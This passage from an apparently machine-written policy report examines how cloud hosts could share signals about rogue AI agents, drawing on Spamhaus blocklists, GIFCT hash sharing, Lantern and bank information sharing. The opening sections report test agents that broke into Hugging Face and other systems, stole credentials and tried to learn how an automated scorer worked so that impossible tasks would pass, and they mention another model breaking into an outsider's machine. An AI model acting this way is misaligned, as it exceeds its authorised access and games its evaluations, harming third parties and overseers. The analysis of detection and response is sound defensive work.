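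Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with the attacker's commands passing through public services. The company had detected the intrusion through AI-assisted monitoring, closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. But it could not identify the model behind the agents, so it had no company to complain to. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Much of the evidence came from logs that Hugging Face had recovered from the program at Modal.

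The main notices went out in this order:

| Date | Sender | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI | JFrog, the maker of Artifactory | A flaw that agents had exploited in June |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | The public | An intrusion by unidentified AI agents |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | A customer's question about whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Stolen Hugging Face credentials that needed replacing |
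| July 20 | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Two of the credentials already replaced; other traces in common |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The public | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's question to July 16, based on a conference talk, but OpenAI's written report gives July 17. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the victim it was talking to knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

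OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered by accident that their investigations were connected. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents and to the Organization 1 account. They found Hugging Face credentials among the account's files, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them. It had also seen the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, so three kinds of indicator matched as soon as the companies shared their findings.

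The damage might have been smaller if the two companies had compared findings earlier. On July 19, while their investigations were still separate, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters. Hugging Face had said in its public notice that it had extracted indicators of compromise, but it did not list them. If it had published the server's name on July 16, OpenAI could have recognised it. Hugging Face had reasons to hold back, though, because attackers can also use a public list to learn what to change, and it may not yet have understood what the name meant.

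OpenAI also had internal warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On July 5 OpenAI found that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It rebuilt the service and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one of the company's teams had seen the message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand its significance. An abuse report from another company could be lost between teams in the same way.

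The public notices also caused confusion about Modal. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) called Modal the second company the agents had hacked. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face amended its report on July 29 to clarify that Modal's infrastructure was intact. Modal's statement does not give a date when anyone first told the company about the relay.

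Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Most of the agents' tasks were impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. A host that receives an abuse report would usually have only the victim's guess about the motive.

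### How long companies take to disclose incidents

Other companies can learn about an agent's misconduct from a public disclosure, but disclosures tend to be late. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* covers a list of 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

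Manifold Security compiled the list, and it sells AI security products, so it gains from concern about such delays. The list also omits incidents that nobody disclosed. A company may warn the affected parties privately long before it tells the public, so the 70 days doesn't measure how long victims wait. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly 12 days after its agents reached Modal, much faster than the median, and was still notifying the owners of other services on July 28 (OpenAI, 2026).

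Part of the delay comes before a company knows it has anything to report. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a test in January 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic had used an AI agent to help search 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search missed this one, and staff found it only in August. OpenAI told ITPro that it reviews the most severe cases first and that the field has no clear standard for reporting misconduct by AI models. Its agents had also left messages on ten small websites, including a chemistry teacher's, which outside investigators reported to Reuters while OpenAI was still conducting its review.

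### What host C's report would achieve

In the hypothetical case, C writes to A about the one address it has seen. A checks its logs, finds the account and suspends it. C has to do little more than send an email, and doesn't need a contract with A or access to A's customer records. A alone is responsible for the decision, so a customer whose account is suspended by mistake knows where to appeal.

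A has now removed one of the population's 60 accounts there. If C's machines also communicate with five others, C can report those too, but it can't report accounts that never contact it. The 20 nearly idle accounts at E produce too little traffic to prompt complaints. Each report waits in a separate queue, and when a host suspends an account on Monday, the agents have until Tuesday to move the work elsewhere. B and D may have received reports about the same wallet from other victims, but an abuse desk has no routine reason to ask another host what reports it has received.

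## Blocklists and the private power of Spamhaus

A blocklist operator examines the evidence once and publishes the result, and thousands of networks act on it without investigating the case again. If host C reports an address only to host A, hosts B and D don't learn about it, but if a list operator published the same address, every subscriber could block it within minutes.

The best-known blocklists are for email. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) traces them to 1997, when the software engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began listing addresses that had sent them spam. Other network managers wanted the list, so the two distributed it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn names into numerical addresses. The list hurt spammers who sent from fixed addresses, so they began relaying messages through other people's badly secured mail servers, and new lists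 had to cover those too. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) reports that by 2012 there were more than 700 public lists, and that tens of thousands of sites used the popular ones.

### How a mail server looks up an address

Suppose a mail server uses a blocklist called bad.example.com, and a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to it. The server reverses the order of the four numbers and adds the list's name, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. It reverses them because the most general part comes first in an IP address but last in a domain name. The server then looks up this name as it would look up a website's.

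If the address is on the list, the reply is a code, usually 127.0.0.2, which has the form of an IP address but serves only as a signal. The operator can attach a line of text giving the reason. If the address isn't on the list, the reply is that no such name exists.

The mail server's owner decides how to use a listing. Many servers refuse the connection, while others add the listing to a spam score along with other evidence. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* explains that when a server refuses a message during delivery, the sender receives a notice giving the cause. Checking the blocklist usually takes a few milliseconds and happens before the message arrives, so it uses much less computing power than scanning the contents.

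In exchange for this speed, servers lose most of the operator's reasoning. Levine notes that servers usually treat any code as grounds for refusal, even on lists that use different codes for different kinds of abuse. Some codes don't indicate abuse at all. Spamhaus returns 127.255.255.254 when a query comes through a public DNS service that it doesn't support, and a server that mistakes this error for a listing may refuse all its incoming mail.

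### Spamhaus's lists, and how an address gets on and off them

Spamhaus investigates spam and related abuse, and estimates that its data protect billions of mailboxes. Mail servers can query its main email blocklists as a single list called ZEN.

| List | What it contains | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Addresses that investigators connect with spammers, malware, phishing pages, botnet controllers or hosts that shelter them | 127.0.0.2 |
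| Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | Further sources of spam | 127.0.0.3 |
| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | Computers infected with malware or belonging to a botnet | 127.0.0.4 |
| DROP | Whole ranges that malicious actors own or operate | 127.0.0.9, together with 127.0.0.2 |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | Ranges that should not send email directly, such as home broadband | 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 |

The SBL involves the most human judgement. Spamhaus lists an address there if it "appears" to the organisation that spammers or other abusers control the address, use it or have been given access to it. Spamhaus counts email as spam if somebody sent it in bulk to people who hadn't asked for it, regardless of its content or legality. The SBL usually has 30,000 to 40,000 entries. Spamhaus uses some of them only to warn the host of bad behaviour, and these don't cause any blocking. According to the email-deliverability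 company Warmy, software adds addresses to the CSS, and their users can get them removed with an online form.

When investigators add an address to the SBL, they email the company responsible for it. Only that company can ask for removal, so a customer who has cleaned up a hacked server must first convince the host's abuse desk, and the host must then tell Spamhaus how the problem was solved. Spamhaus charges nothing for removal but calls it Spamhaus's "sole decision". It rebuilds the list every five minutes, so a successful request takes effect quickly. Removal from the PBL is easier because a PBL entry isn't an accusation. An administrator who runs a mail server at a fixed address can exclude that address themselves, and the change takes about 15 minutes.

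Spamhaus assigns each SBL entry to the company at the top of the registry record and sends its notices to that company. In the five-host case, if E resold machines on A's addresses, an SBL entry for those addresses would count against A in Spamhaus's statistics. Unlike an ordinary abuse report, this gives A a reason to supervise E.

### Escalation to a host's other customers

A host can ignore a listing if the spammer pays well and nobody else suffers. Spamhaus can remove that option by escalating, which means extending the listing from one address to the host's own infrastructure, a wider range, the host's whole network or even related networks. It may do this when a host, for example, ignores notices for a long time, claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back, or sells "bulletproof" hosting, which comes with a promise to disregard complaints. In slides for network operators,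 Spamhaus (2024) called escalation a last resort, said such cases were very few, and listed dishonesty and refusal to act as further triggers.

Suppose a host has a block of 256 addresses. A spammer rents one of them, and a hundred small businesses run mail servers on others. After Spamhaus lists the whole block, networks that use the SBL refuse the businesses' email too. The businesses complain to the host, and some leave. The host now loses more revenue than the spammer pays, so it has a commercial reason to end the spammer's contract. Escalation works by harming the other customers, because the host has no new reason to act unless it loses business.

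How much pressure an email blocklist puts on a host depends on how much its customers need email. A web host's customers need it every day. A customer who trains models on GPUs rented from the neoclouds C or D may never send an email from the machine, so a blocklist would put little pressure on either company. A company that supplies a host's internet connection can apply more pressure, since it can disconnect the host altogether.

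### Legitimate authority or unaccountable power

Spamhaus has no legal mandate for any of this. The argument that its authority is still legitimate starts from the fact that using its blocklists is voluntary. Lewis and Sergeant describe a listing as an opinion that blocks nothing until a mail administrator chooses to follow it. The owner of a mail server can refuse email from anybody, and can therefore take advice on whom to refuse.

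This is convincing for a single server. But when tens of thousands of servers follow the same advice, one judgement can cut a business off from many of its correspondents, and almost nobody who refuses its email has seen the evidence. Levine writes that a manager who uses such lists is "entrusting part of his or her server management" to the people who run them. The users of those servers haven't chosen the list, and many won't know that it exists.

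Published criteria are supposed to make that trust reasonable. Lewis and Sergeant hold that operators must state their criteria and list only what meets them, but they leave the content of the criteria to the operator. They even accept "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator, provided the operator discloses the practice. Operators can also keep their exact methods secret. MailChannels' *fifty questions for spamhaus with our answers*, an outsider's view, gives the usual reason: spammers who knew the threshold would stay just below it. That is a good reason, but the secrecy means a host can read the rule it has broken and still be unable to check whether Spamhaus applies it evenly.

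Administrators can also stop using a blocklist. If it blocks too much wanted email, their users complain and they switch to another list, so an operator that wants to keep its subscribers has to be accurate. This pressure is limited because administrators hear mainly from the people who were expecting a message. A business whose email bounced isn't the administrator's customer, so its complaint carries less weight.

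The opposite argument, that Spamhaus holds unaccountable power, starts with that business, which never agreed to the criteria and can't opt out of them. One reply is that nobody has a right to have a stranger accept their email. Another is that a customer can move to a host with a better reputation. Moving is realistic for a firm with one small server, but much less so for the host, which would have to give every customer a new address.

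The appeal process is also weak, because the organisation that made the listing decides whether to remove it. A customer of a negligent host may be unable to appeal an SBL listing at all. Lewis and Sergeant advise most operators against restricting who can ask for removal. In Spamhaus's defence, the host controls the machine and is best placed to confirm that the abuse has stopped. Warmy mentions a "European Review Team" for disputed SBL entries, but a review within the same organisation would not be independent. Some listed companies, including the marketing firm e360, have gone to court instead.

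Some blocklist operators have abused their position or shut down carelessly. Lewis and Sergeant report that several lists shut down by listing every address on the internet, sometimes without warning, to make administrators stop querying them. Others demanded a fee or a charitable donation for removal, which Lewis and Sergeant compare to a protection racket. Spamhaus doesn't charge for removal, and its good reputation is probably a large part of why administrators chose it. Still, a bad operator loses users to competing lists only after it has done damage.

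Escalation is the hardest part to defend. Lewis and Sergeant see nothing wrong with listings broader than the evidence, as long as the operator announces them, because some administrators want a strict list. The administrators' agreement justifies a network in refusing email from an address that has sent spam, and perhaps from a neighbouring address that is likely to, but it can't justify harming a third party, such as a bakery whose email is cut off to put pressure on its host.

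The better defence of escalation is that it works. A host that profits from spammers may respond to nothing else, and everyone who receives email benefits when the host gives in. To judge this defence, we would need to know how often hosts give in and how many innocent customers lose email in the meantime. Spamhaus says that escalations are few, which would limit the total harm but doesn't show whether each one is worth it.

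### How much lists overlap, and how often they are wrong

A blocklist is one kind of threat feed, which is a regularly updated list of indicators. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), by Li, Dunn and colleagues, found very little overlap among 47 feeds of IP addresses, collected mainly between December 2017 and July 2018. This limits how far a host can use one list to check another. In the feeds of addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% of entries appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for addresses that guess passwords and over 97% for botnets, malware, exploits and spam. Data from 2016 showed similar results.

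Low overlap could mean that the feeds contain many errors or that each one covers a different small part of a large problem. Li and colleagues found good evidence for the second explanation for scanning. They used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where nearly all arriving traffic is suspicious. In three months it recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds together contained 1.7% of these, and only around 10% of those that had probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day. The telescope had recorded 85% of the addresses in the feeds, so most of the entries were probably right. The feeds typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest feed took almost nine days.

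Nobody has a complete list of the world's malicious addresses, so the researchers could only look for obvious mistakes. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that was unreachable when it appeared, although some feeds may include such addresses on purpose. Twenty-one feeds, including some of those 33, contained addresses belonging to very popular websites, such as GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. One paid feed of malware addresses contained 3,489 that belonged to content delivery networks, which serve many websites from shared machines. These were only 1.6% of the new entries, but blocking shared addresses like these cut off thousands of unrelated sites in Austria. None of the feeds named in the study is a Spamhaus list, so these error rates may not apply to the SBL.

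Paying more doesn't solve the problem. Top vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors. One of the researchers worked as an intern at a company that subscribed to both. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of a group's indicators came from both, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors reported the same indicator, the later one was on average more than a month behind. The delay estimate rests on only 16 indicators that one vendor reported first and 28 that the other reported first, so it is much less certain than the low overlap.

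The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. Few worried about the threats a feed missed. They preferred small, carefully selected feeds because false alarms took up their analysts' time. A host's abuse desk would probably have the same preference, with good reason, because wrong suspensions drive customers away. But feeds chosen this way could miss most of a rogue population without any subscriber noticing.

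Adding contributors improves a blocklist less than one might expect. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published a free blocklist, mostly using data from existing industry sources. The list had few false positives, but only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains were related to COVID-19, and the rest were general abuse such as phishing. The coalition contributed more new information on the COVID-related domains. Existing systems already covered 25.1% of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. A group of hosts might therefore do better with a narrow list of suspected rogue-agent accounts than with a general list of bad customers.

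Low overlap is also a problem for any rule that requires two sources to confirm an indicator before a host acts. Such a rule would remove many errors, but if hosts' findings overlapped as little as these feeds do, it would also remove nearly all the correct entries.

### Innocent users of a listed address

Internet providers move home customers from one address to another, so an address listed for good reason can belong to somebody innocent by the time a network blocks it. Spamhaus therefore warns website owners against using the XBL to block visitors, since the person they block is probably not the one with the infected computer. Blocking visitors with the PBL would be worse, because it lists millions of ordinary home broadband connections whose users have done nothing wrong. Both lists work well for filtering incoming email, which is what they were built to do.

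If a cloud host ends a spammer's contract and gives the address to a new customer, that customer inherits the listing until Spamhaus removes it. Lewis and Sergeant therefore recommend that most entries expire unless the abuse continues, and they have seen error rates on some automated lists rise as entries age. Expiry doesn't help when many people share an address at the same time, as Giotsas and Fayed found behind VPNs and some internet providers, because the blocklist operator has to list all of them or none.

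### A blocklist for the five hosts

Suppose the five hosts set up a blocklist of their own. C discovers its 40 rogue accounts, and the list's operator confirms the finding and publishes the details, which could include IP addresses. A could then check whether any of its customers had contacted those addresses. But an address identifies a rented machine, which the agents can replace in minutes. The hosts would have to list wallets, payment tokens or email addresses to recognise the same customer at another host.

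Outsiders can see and test an IP address. A mail administrator who doubts a listing can check it against the email that has arrived from that address, and Lewis and Sergeant recommend trial periods for this purpose. A can't test C's claim about a customer this way. Even if A finds the same wallet in its own records, the evidence of abuse is on C's machines, so A has to trust C or the operator.

Queries to a shared customer list could also reveal private data to its operator. Levine points out that a blocklist operator can estimate how much email an address sends by counting the queries about it. If a host queried a customer list at every sign-up, the operator could learn who was opening accounts and where. A host could avoid this by downloading the whole list, as large mail networks do, but then every subscriber would hold a copy of every host's suspects. Anyone can look up an IP address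 on Spamhaus's website, which helps honest users find out why their email bounces. If a customer list were equally open, a rogue agent could check its wallets before each sign-up and discard the ones that the hosts had discovered. If the operator closed the list to outsiders, innocent customers couldn't check it either.

A mistaken suspension also does much more harm than a mistaken blocklisting. The sender of a refused email gets a notice and can try again later or telephone. Suspending an account may cut off a shop's website, orders and customer records all at once. Lewis and Sergeant ask blocklist operators to answer removal requests within two days and require an answer within seven. Waiting a week without its servers could ruin a small business, whereas a week of bounced email would be a serious nuisance.

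Hosts could avoid most of this harm by using the list only at sign-up. Refusing a new account is closer to refusing an email, because the applicant has nothing running there yet. D might ask an applicant with a listed wallet for an identity document or a different means of payment, just as some mail servers count a listing toward a spam score instead of blocking the message outright. When C suspends its 40 accounts and the agents try to replace them at D, they would need a new wallet, funded in a way D can't trace to the old one.

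A list used in this way would do nothing about the 160 accounts that the population already has at the other four hosts. To reach them, each host would have to compare the list with its existing customers and investigate the matches. Escalation could do little about the 20 nearly idle accounts at E. If the list's operator listed E's whole network and the other hosts refused traffic from it, E's honest customers would suffer immediately, while the dormant copies would be affected least because they hardly use the network.

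## Shared databases of hashes and account signals

Members of a shared database both supply its entries and use them, whereas subscribers to a blocklist follow one operator's judgement. Internet platforms run such databases to combat terrorist propaganda and child sexual abuse. People use the term "signal sharing" for two different tasks. Content matching means recognising a file that another company has identified, such as a video of an attack. Actor matching means recognising a person or group by an account name, an email address or some other trace that another company has reported.

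A platform that matches a video has its own copy and can watch it. If it matches an email address instead, it has an account under that address, but the behaviour that led to the report took place on another company's servers.

### Matching known files

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter launched a shared database for hashes of terrorist content, according to *Fighting Terror with Tech* by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). The four companies founded GIFCT six months later, and it is now an independent non-profit that runs the database.

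GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how members share hashes. When a member finds a terrorist video on its platform that meets the criteria for inclusion, it computes a hash of the video and adds the hash to the database, without any data about the user. If somebody uploads the same video to a second member's platform, that platform hashes the upload, finds the match and passes the video to a human reviewer. The second member then decides under its own rules whether to remove the video.

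The database holds exact and perceptual hashes. An exact hash, such as SHA-256, matches only identical files. Perceptual hashes, such as PDQ, are similar when two pictures look alike. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* quotes GIFCT's explanation of one method, in which software turns the picture black and white, resizes it to a standard format and applies a discrete cosine transform. The transform describes the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark.

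Suppose a picture's hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros. The hash of a slightly cropped copy might differ from the original's in 10 places, while the hash of an unrelated picture would differ in about 128. A platform could then treat two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in fewer than 30 places. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also match more unrelated pictures.

At the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, including 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and only 200 texts. Each item has about six hashes on average because an item can have many near-identical versions.

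At first, the database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT added attackers' recordings of their own violence in 2019, and later manifestos and branded propaganda. Members now label content by type. About 92% of the hashes have a label, and three-quarters of those are for glorification of terrorist acts, which takes more interpretation to identify than a direct threat.

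GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic and GitHub joined the forum in 2025. The forum had 39 members by the end of that year. Neither company is on GIFCT's list of members that use the hash database or are connecting to it, so membership doesn't show that an AI company exchanges hashes.

### Declaring an emergency

In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT's members responded by creating the Content Incident Protocol, a procedure for declaring an emergency and sharing hashes of an attacker's material. The protocol is the closest working model of what hosts might do if they discovered a rogue AI population.

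Under GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, an incident had to involve a real attack and a video of it, made by the attacker or an accomplice, that showed a murder or attempted murder. The video also had to be spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it would inevitably reach them. If GIFCT's operating board declared an incident, members could add hashes of the video and related material, and GIFCT sent them regular updates. The incident ended when members confirmed that the material was appearing noticeably less often.

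After a shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m. on May 14, 2022, and ended it at 6:31 p.m. the next day. In those 26 hours, members added hashes of about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos to the shared database. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) acknowledges that the database did not yet accept PDFs or web links, so it couldn't help members catch the manifesto as a document or links to copies of the video on other companies' sites. Members were already exchanging information before the activation, and they had rehearsed the protocol with GIFCT four days earlier (GIFCT, 2022).

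GIFCT has published the times at which it activated the protocol, and its annual report gives the number of hashes labelled with each attack.

| Attack | Activation, US Eastern time | Hashes at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Halle, Germany | October 9, 2019, 1:09 p.m. | 32,258 |
| Buffalo, United States | May 14, 2022, 4:52 p.m. | 46,280 |
| Memphis, United States | September 7, 2022, 9:06 p.m. | 3,703 |
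| Louisville, United States | April 10, 2023, 12:02 p.m. | 3 |
| Perry, United States | January 4, 2024, 3:50 p.m. | 41 |
| Levittown, United States | January 31, 2024, 12:41 a.m. | 757 |
| Eskişehir, Türkiye | August 12, 2024, 6:24 p.m. | 1,378 |
| Pirkkala, Finland | May 20, 2025, 10:13 a.m. | 99 |

For a ninth attack, in Glendale, Arizona, GIFCT gives a time of exactly noon on May 20, 2020, which may be a placeholder. GIFCT doesn't list when each attack began, so these times can't show how quickly it reacted. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) proposes the time taken to activate as one measure of performance. The last column shows that a declaration is a poor predictor of how much material will follow.

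In 2025 GIFCT replaced the protocol with three types of activation, defined in *The Incident Response Framework*. A Perpetrator Content Incident serves the same purpose as the old protocol and still requires a decision by the board. A Digital Footprint Incident involves an attacker who had a significant online presence but made no recording. An Incident Advisory covers events about which little is clear. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 21 activations between January and October 2, 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025. Seven of the 21 were Perpetrator Content Incidents and six were Digital Footprint Incidents.

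Hosts could copy the principle that a declaration widens what members may share without forcing any of them to act. The trigger would be harder to copy, because a video of an attempted murder is easy to recognise, but the first sign of a rogue population might be 40 accounts at host C with steady GPU use. A Digital Footprint Incident is a closer parallel, because members look for traces of an actor instead of copies of a file.

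### Matching suspects with Lantern

Lantern is a program for sharing signals about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against such abuse, launched it in November 2023 after a two-year pilot. Meta (2023), which supplied the technology, explains that offenders use several services at once and may continue on one site after losing an account on another. AI agents suspended by one host could likewise continue operating at another.

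The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts four kinds of signal that members shared during the year:

| Signal | Number shared |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for AI generators | 32,729 |
| Account information | 6,941 |
| Total | 983,602 |

Only 0.7% of the signals were account information, so by volume Lantern mostly matches content. But account information made up 2,283 of the 2,375 signals for grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them. This is presumably because a conversation leaves no standard file to hash. A rogue agent that earns money, rents machines and sends messages would pose a similar problem.

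A company that wants to join Lantern must apply and sign an agreement with the other participants. The Tech Coalition checks that the company has staff who can review signals and investigate by hand, and a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their information. Participants must also complete training and a compliance review every year. At the end of 2025, Lantern had 28 technology companies and three financial institutions, but only 15 companies shared signals that year.

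Each signal shared through Lantern must concern a breach of a platform's rules against child sexual exploitation. Sharing it must be legal, and the signal must be necessary and proportionate. Someone must review it manually and attach at least one standard tag before uploading it. Lantern does not enforce anything automatically. A recipient must investigate for itself and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules.

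During the Lantern pilot, the file-storage company MEGA shared web links that it had removed for breaking its child-safety rules. Meta used them to start a wider investigation on its own platforms, removed over 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts, and sent its findings back to Lantern. Meta doesn't say how many of these removals it later reversed.

Two cases from 2025 are closer to what hosts would need. Meta shared signals from a suspected abuse network, and the payment company Block used them to find 18 linked Cash App accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, the payments alone would have been hard to recognise as related to child abuse. In the other case, Meta shared account names and links from Discord, and Roblox used them to find alternate accounts of a user it had already banned.

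Companies reported acting on 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern (another page of the same document gives 31,485). This was less than a third of the 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The Tech Coalition says yearly changes reflect how companies process signals and track results. It also notes a decline in account information, which may explain part of the fall. Reporting is voluntary, so the true totals may be higher. The reported figures also don't show how many of the actions were mistakes.

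Lantern would probably be too slow for rogue AIs that can rent new machines in minutes. In 2025 only five companies connected their own software to it. Another 22 used its web interface, and four had not yet set up access.

### How one member's mistake reaches the others

Civil-society organisations objected to GIFCT's database before Lantern existed. In a letter published by the American digital-rights group CDT (2020), they warned that government representatives on GIFCT's advisory committee could lead to censorship outside the law. They also criticised the database's growing scope and GIFCT's lack of transparency. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) adds that sharing usernames and other identifiers increases the risks to privacy and the risk of identifying the wrong person.

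If a member mistakes a news report about an extremist group for the group's own propaganda and adds the report's hash to the database, every other member that checks uploads against the database may flag the report. Such mistakes are plausible. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes a Twitter employee who said that aggressive enforcement against ISIS content could also flag innocent accounts, including Arabic-language broadcasters.

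According to both schemes, a match only starts a review. This is a good safeguard if the reviewer has time to examine the evidence and isn't swayed by the label. But the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which the Tech Coalition commissioned from the consultancy BSR before Lantern's launch, warned that some small companies might be unable to review every signal by hand before acting. It also noted that offenders may move to small platforms because these have weaker defences. The companies that most need shared signals may therefore have the most trouble checking them.

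GIFCT lets members comment on each other's hashes, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, most of which agreed with the entry. The lack of feedback on the rest doesn't show that they are correct, because members may have had no reason to comment or may not have looked. Privacy laws also require members to delete the original content after a time, which can leave them unable to check an entry. Some members remove the hash when that happens.

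One wrong account signal can lead to others that appear to confirm it. Suppose host C wrongly reports a wallet as linked to a rogue AI. Host A finds a customer who paid from that wallet, suspends them and reports their email address. Host D then finds an account with the same wallet and email address and counts two warnings, although both come from C's mistake. D should not treat the second warning as further evidence that the account is rogue, but it could know this only if A had noted in its report that it relied on C's.

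If C later withdrew its report, A's would remain. Lantern participants can delete only the signals they uploaded themselves, and they deleted 44,210 in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. After a deletion, the Tech Coalition keeps only the signal's type and the date it was removed. This protects privacy but would make it harder to find everyone who had relied on a wrong signal.

GIFCT requires its members to handle appeals, but each member decides for itself, so a customer who wins an appeal at one company may have to start again at the next. The Global Network Initiative warns that users may receive no explanation. Users also can't search the databases for their own entries. BSR accepts some secrecy, because publishing how Lantern works could help offenders manipulate it, and suggests showing more to selected outsiders than to the public. GIFCT had an outside research group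 review its database and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out the recommendations during 2025.

The objection to widening the scope is harder to settle because a narrow scope can also be unfair. According to Just Security, a United Nations human-rights expert worries that sanctions lists often rest on political decisions and lack due process. Several of these lists target al-Qaeda, the Taliban and ISIS, so wrongful removals would disproportionately affect Muslim and Middle Eastern users. GIFCT presents its broader criteria partly as a remedy for this bias, but they also give members more to interpret and make the next extension easier to justify.

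The schemes also try to limit government involvement. GIFCT's *FAQs* say that governments have no access to the database. According to BSR, Lantern participants agree to refuse direct contributions from governments and to disclose within 14 days any attempt to gain access.

One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that not using such tools probably carried larger human-rights risks than using them, particularly for children. This argument is strong where the victims are known, but weaker for rogue AI populations, because nobody has documented one, while sharing signals would put innocent customers at risk from the first exchange.

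### Which kind of matching suits AI agents

A known model file, attack tool or start-up script can be hashed like other content, but a small change defeats an exact hash. Perceptual hashing does not easily solve this. It works on pictures because an altered copy must still look like the original to be useful to the person sharing it, whereas an agent can completely rewrite a script as long as it still does the same job.

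Unlike a search for suspicious behaviour, content matching can find copies that aren't running. In the hypothetical case, the 20 nearly idle accounts at E contain the weights and a restart script. But E sees only email addresses and payments, so it couldn't compute the hashes. It could, though, search for a wallet that C had reported.

Actor matching therefore suits most of the 200 accounts better. C could share the wallets and login keys from its 40 accounts, and the other hosts could search their own records for them. Under a rule like Lantern's, a host that found a match would have to investigate before acting, and evidence of card fraud would be enough to act on.

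The same rule would make it harder for E to act. Storing files on a paid account breaks no ordinary rule, so E might find a match but no violation. The hosts could solve this by agreeing that an account breaches their terms if it belongs to a confirmed rogue population. A link between accounts would then be enough to justify suspension, so a wrong link would do much more harm.

Hosts would also need to agree on what makes a population rogue. Lantern has a comparatively clear basis for agreement, because child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries and honest customers have no need of it. GIFCT acknowledges that no universal definition of terrorism exists and bases its criteria on areas where its members broadly agree. Hosts would have less common ground than either scheme to start from, because running an AI agent unattended is a normal use of a rented computer.

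GIFCT's three types of label suggest some narrower definitions. Its labels for listed groups could be adapted for models that a developer has reported stolen, which no customer would have a right to run. Behavioural labels could cover fraud, break-ins and unauthorised copying onto other people's machines. Incident labels could mark accounts that investigators had tied to one declared case, and the hosts could delete them when the case closed. A population that ran a public model such as Qwen, paid its bills and had not yet broken into anything would not fit the first two labels. C would have to persuade the other hosts to declare an incident before it could report those accounts.

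## How banks share suspicions under legal protection

In the United States, a bank can tell a rival that it suspects a customer without waiting for anyone to declare an incident, and the law gives it some protection if the customer sues. Banks have the same problem as hosts, because if a criminal splits stolen money between five banks, each sees only a few ordinary-looking transfers. Congress addressed this in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

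Section 314(b) of the act allows, but does not require, banks to share suspicions with one another. It is easy to confuse with section 314(a), which requires banks to search their records for names the government sends them. Both provisions also cover other financial firms. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, runs both programmes.

### Section 314(a): names from the government

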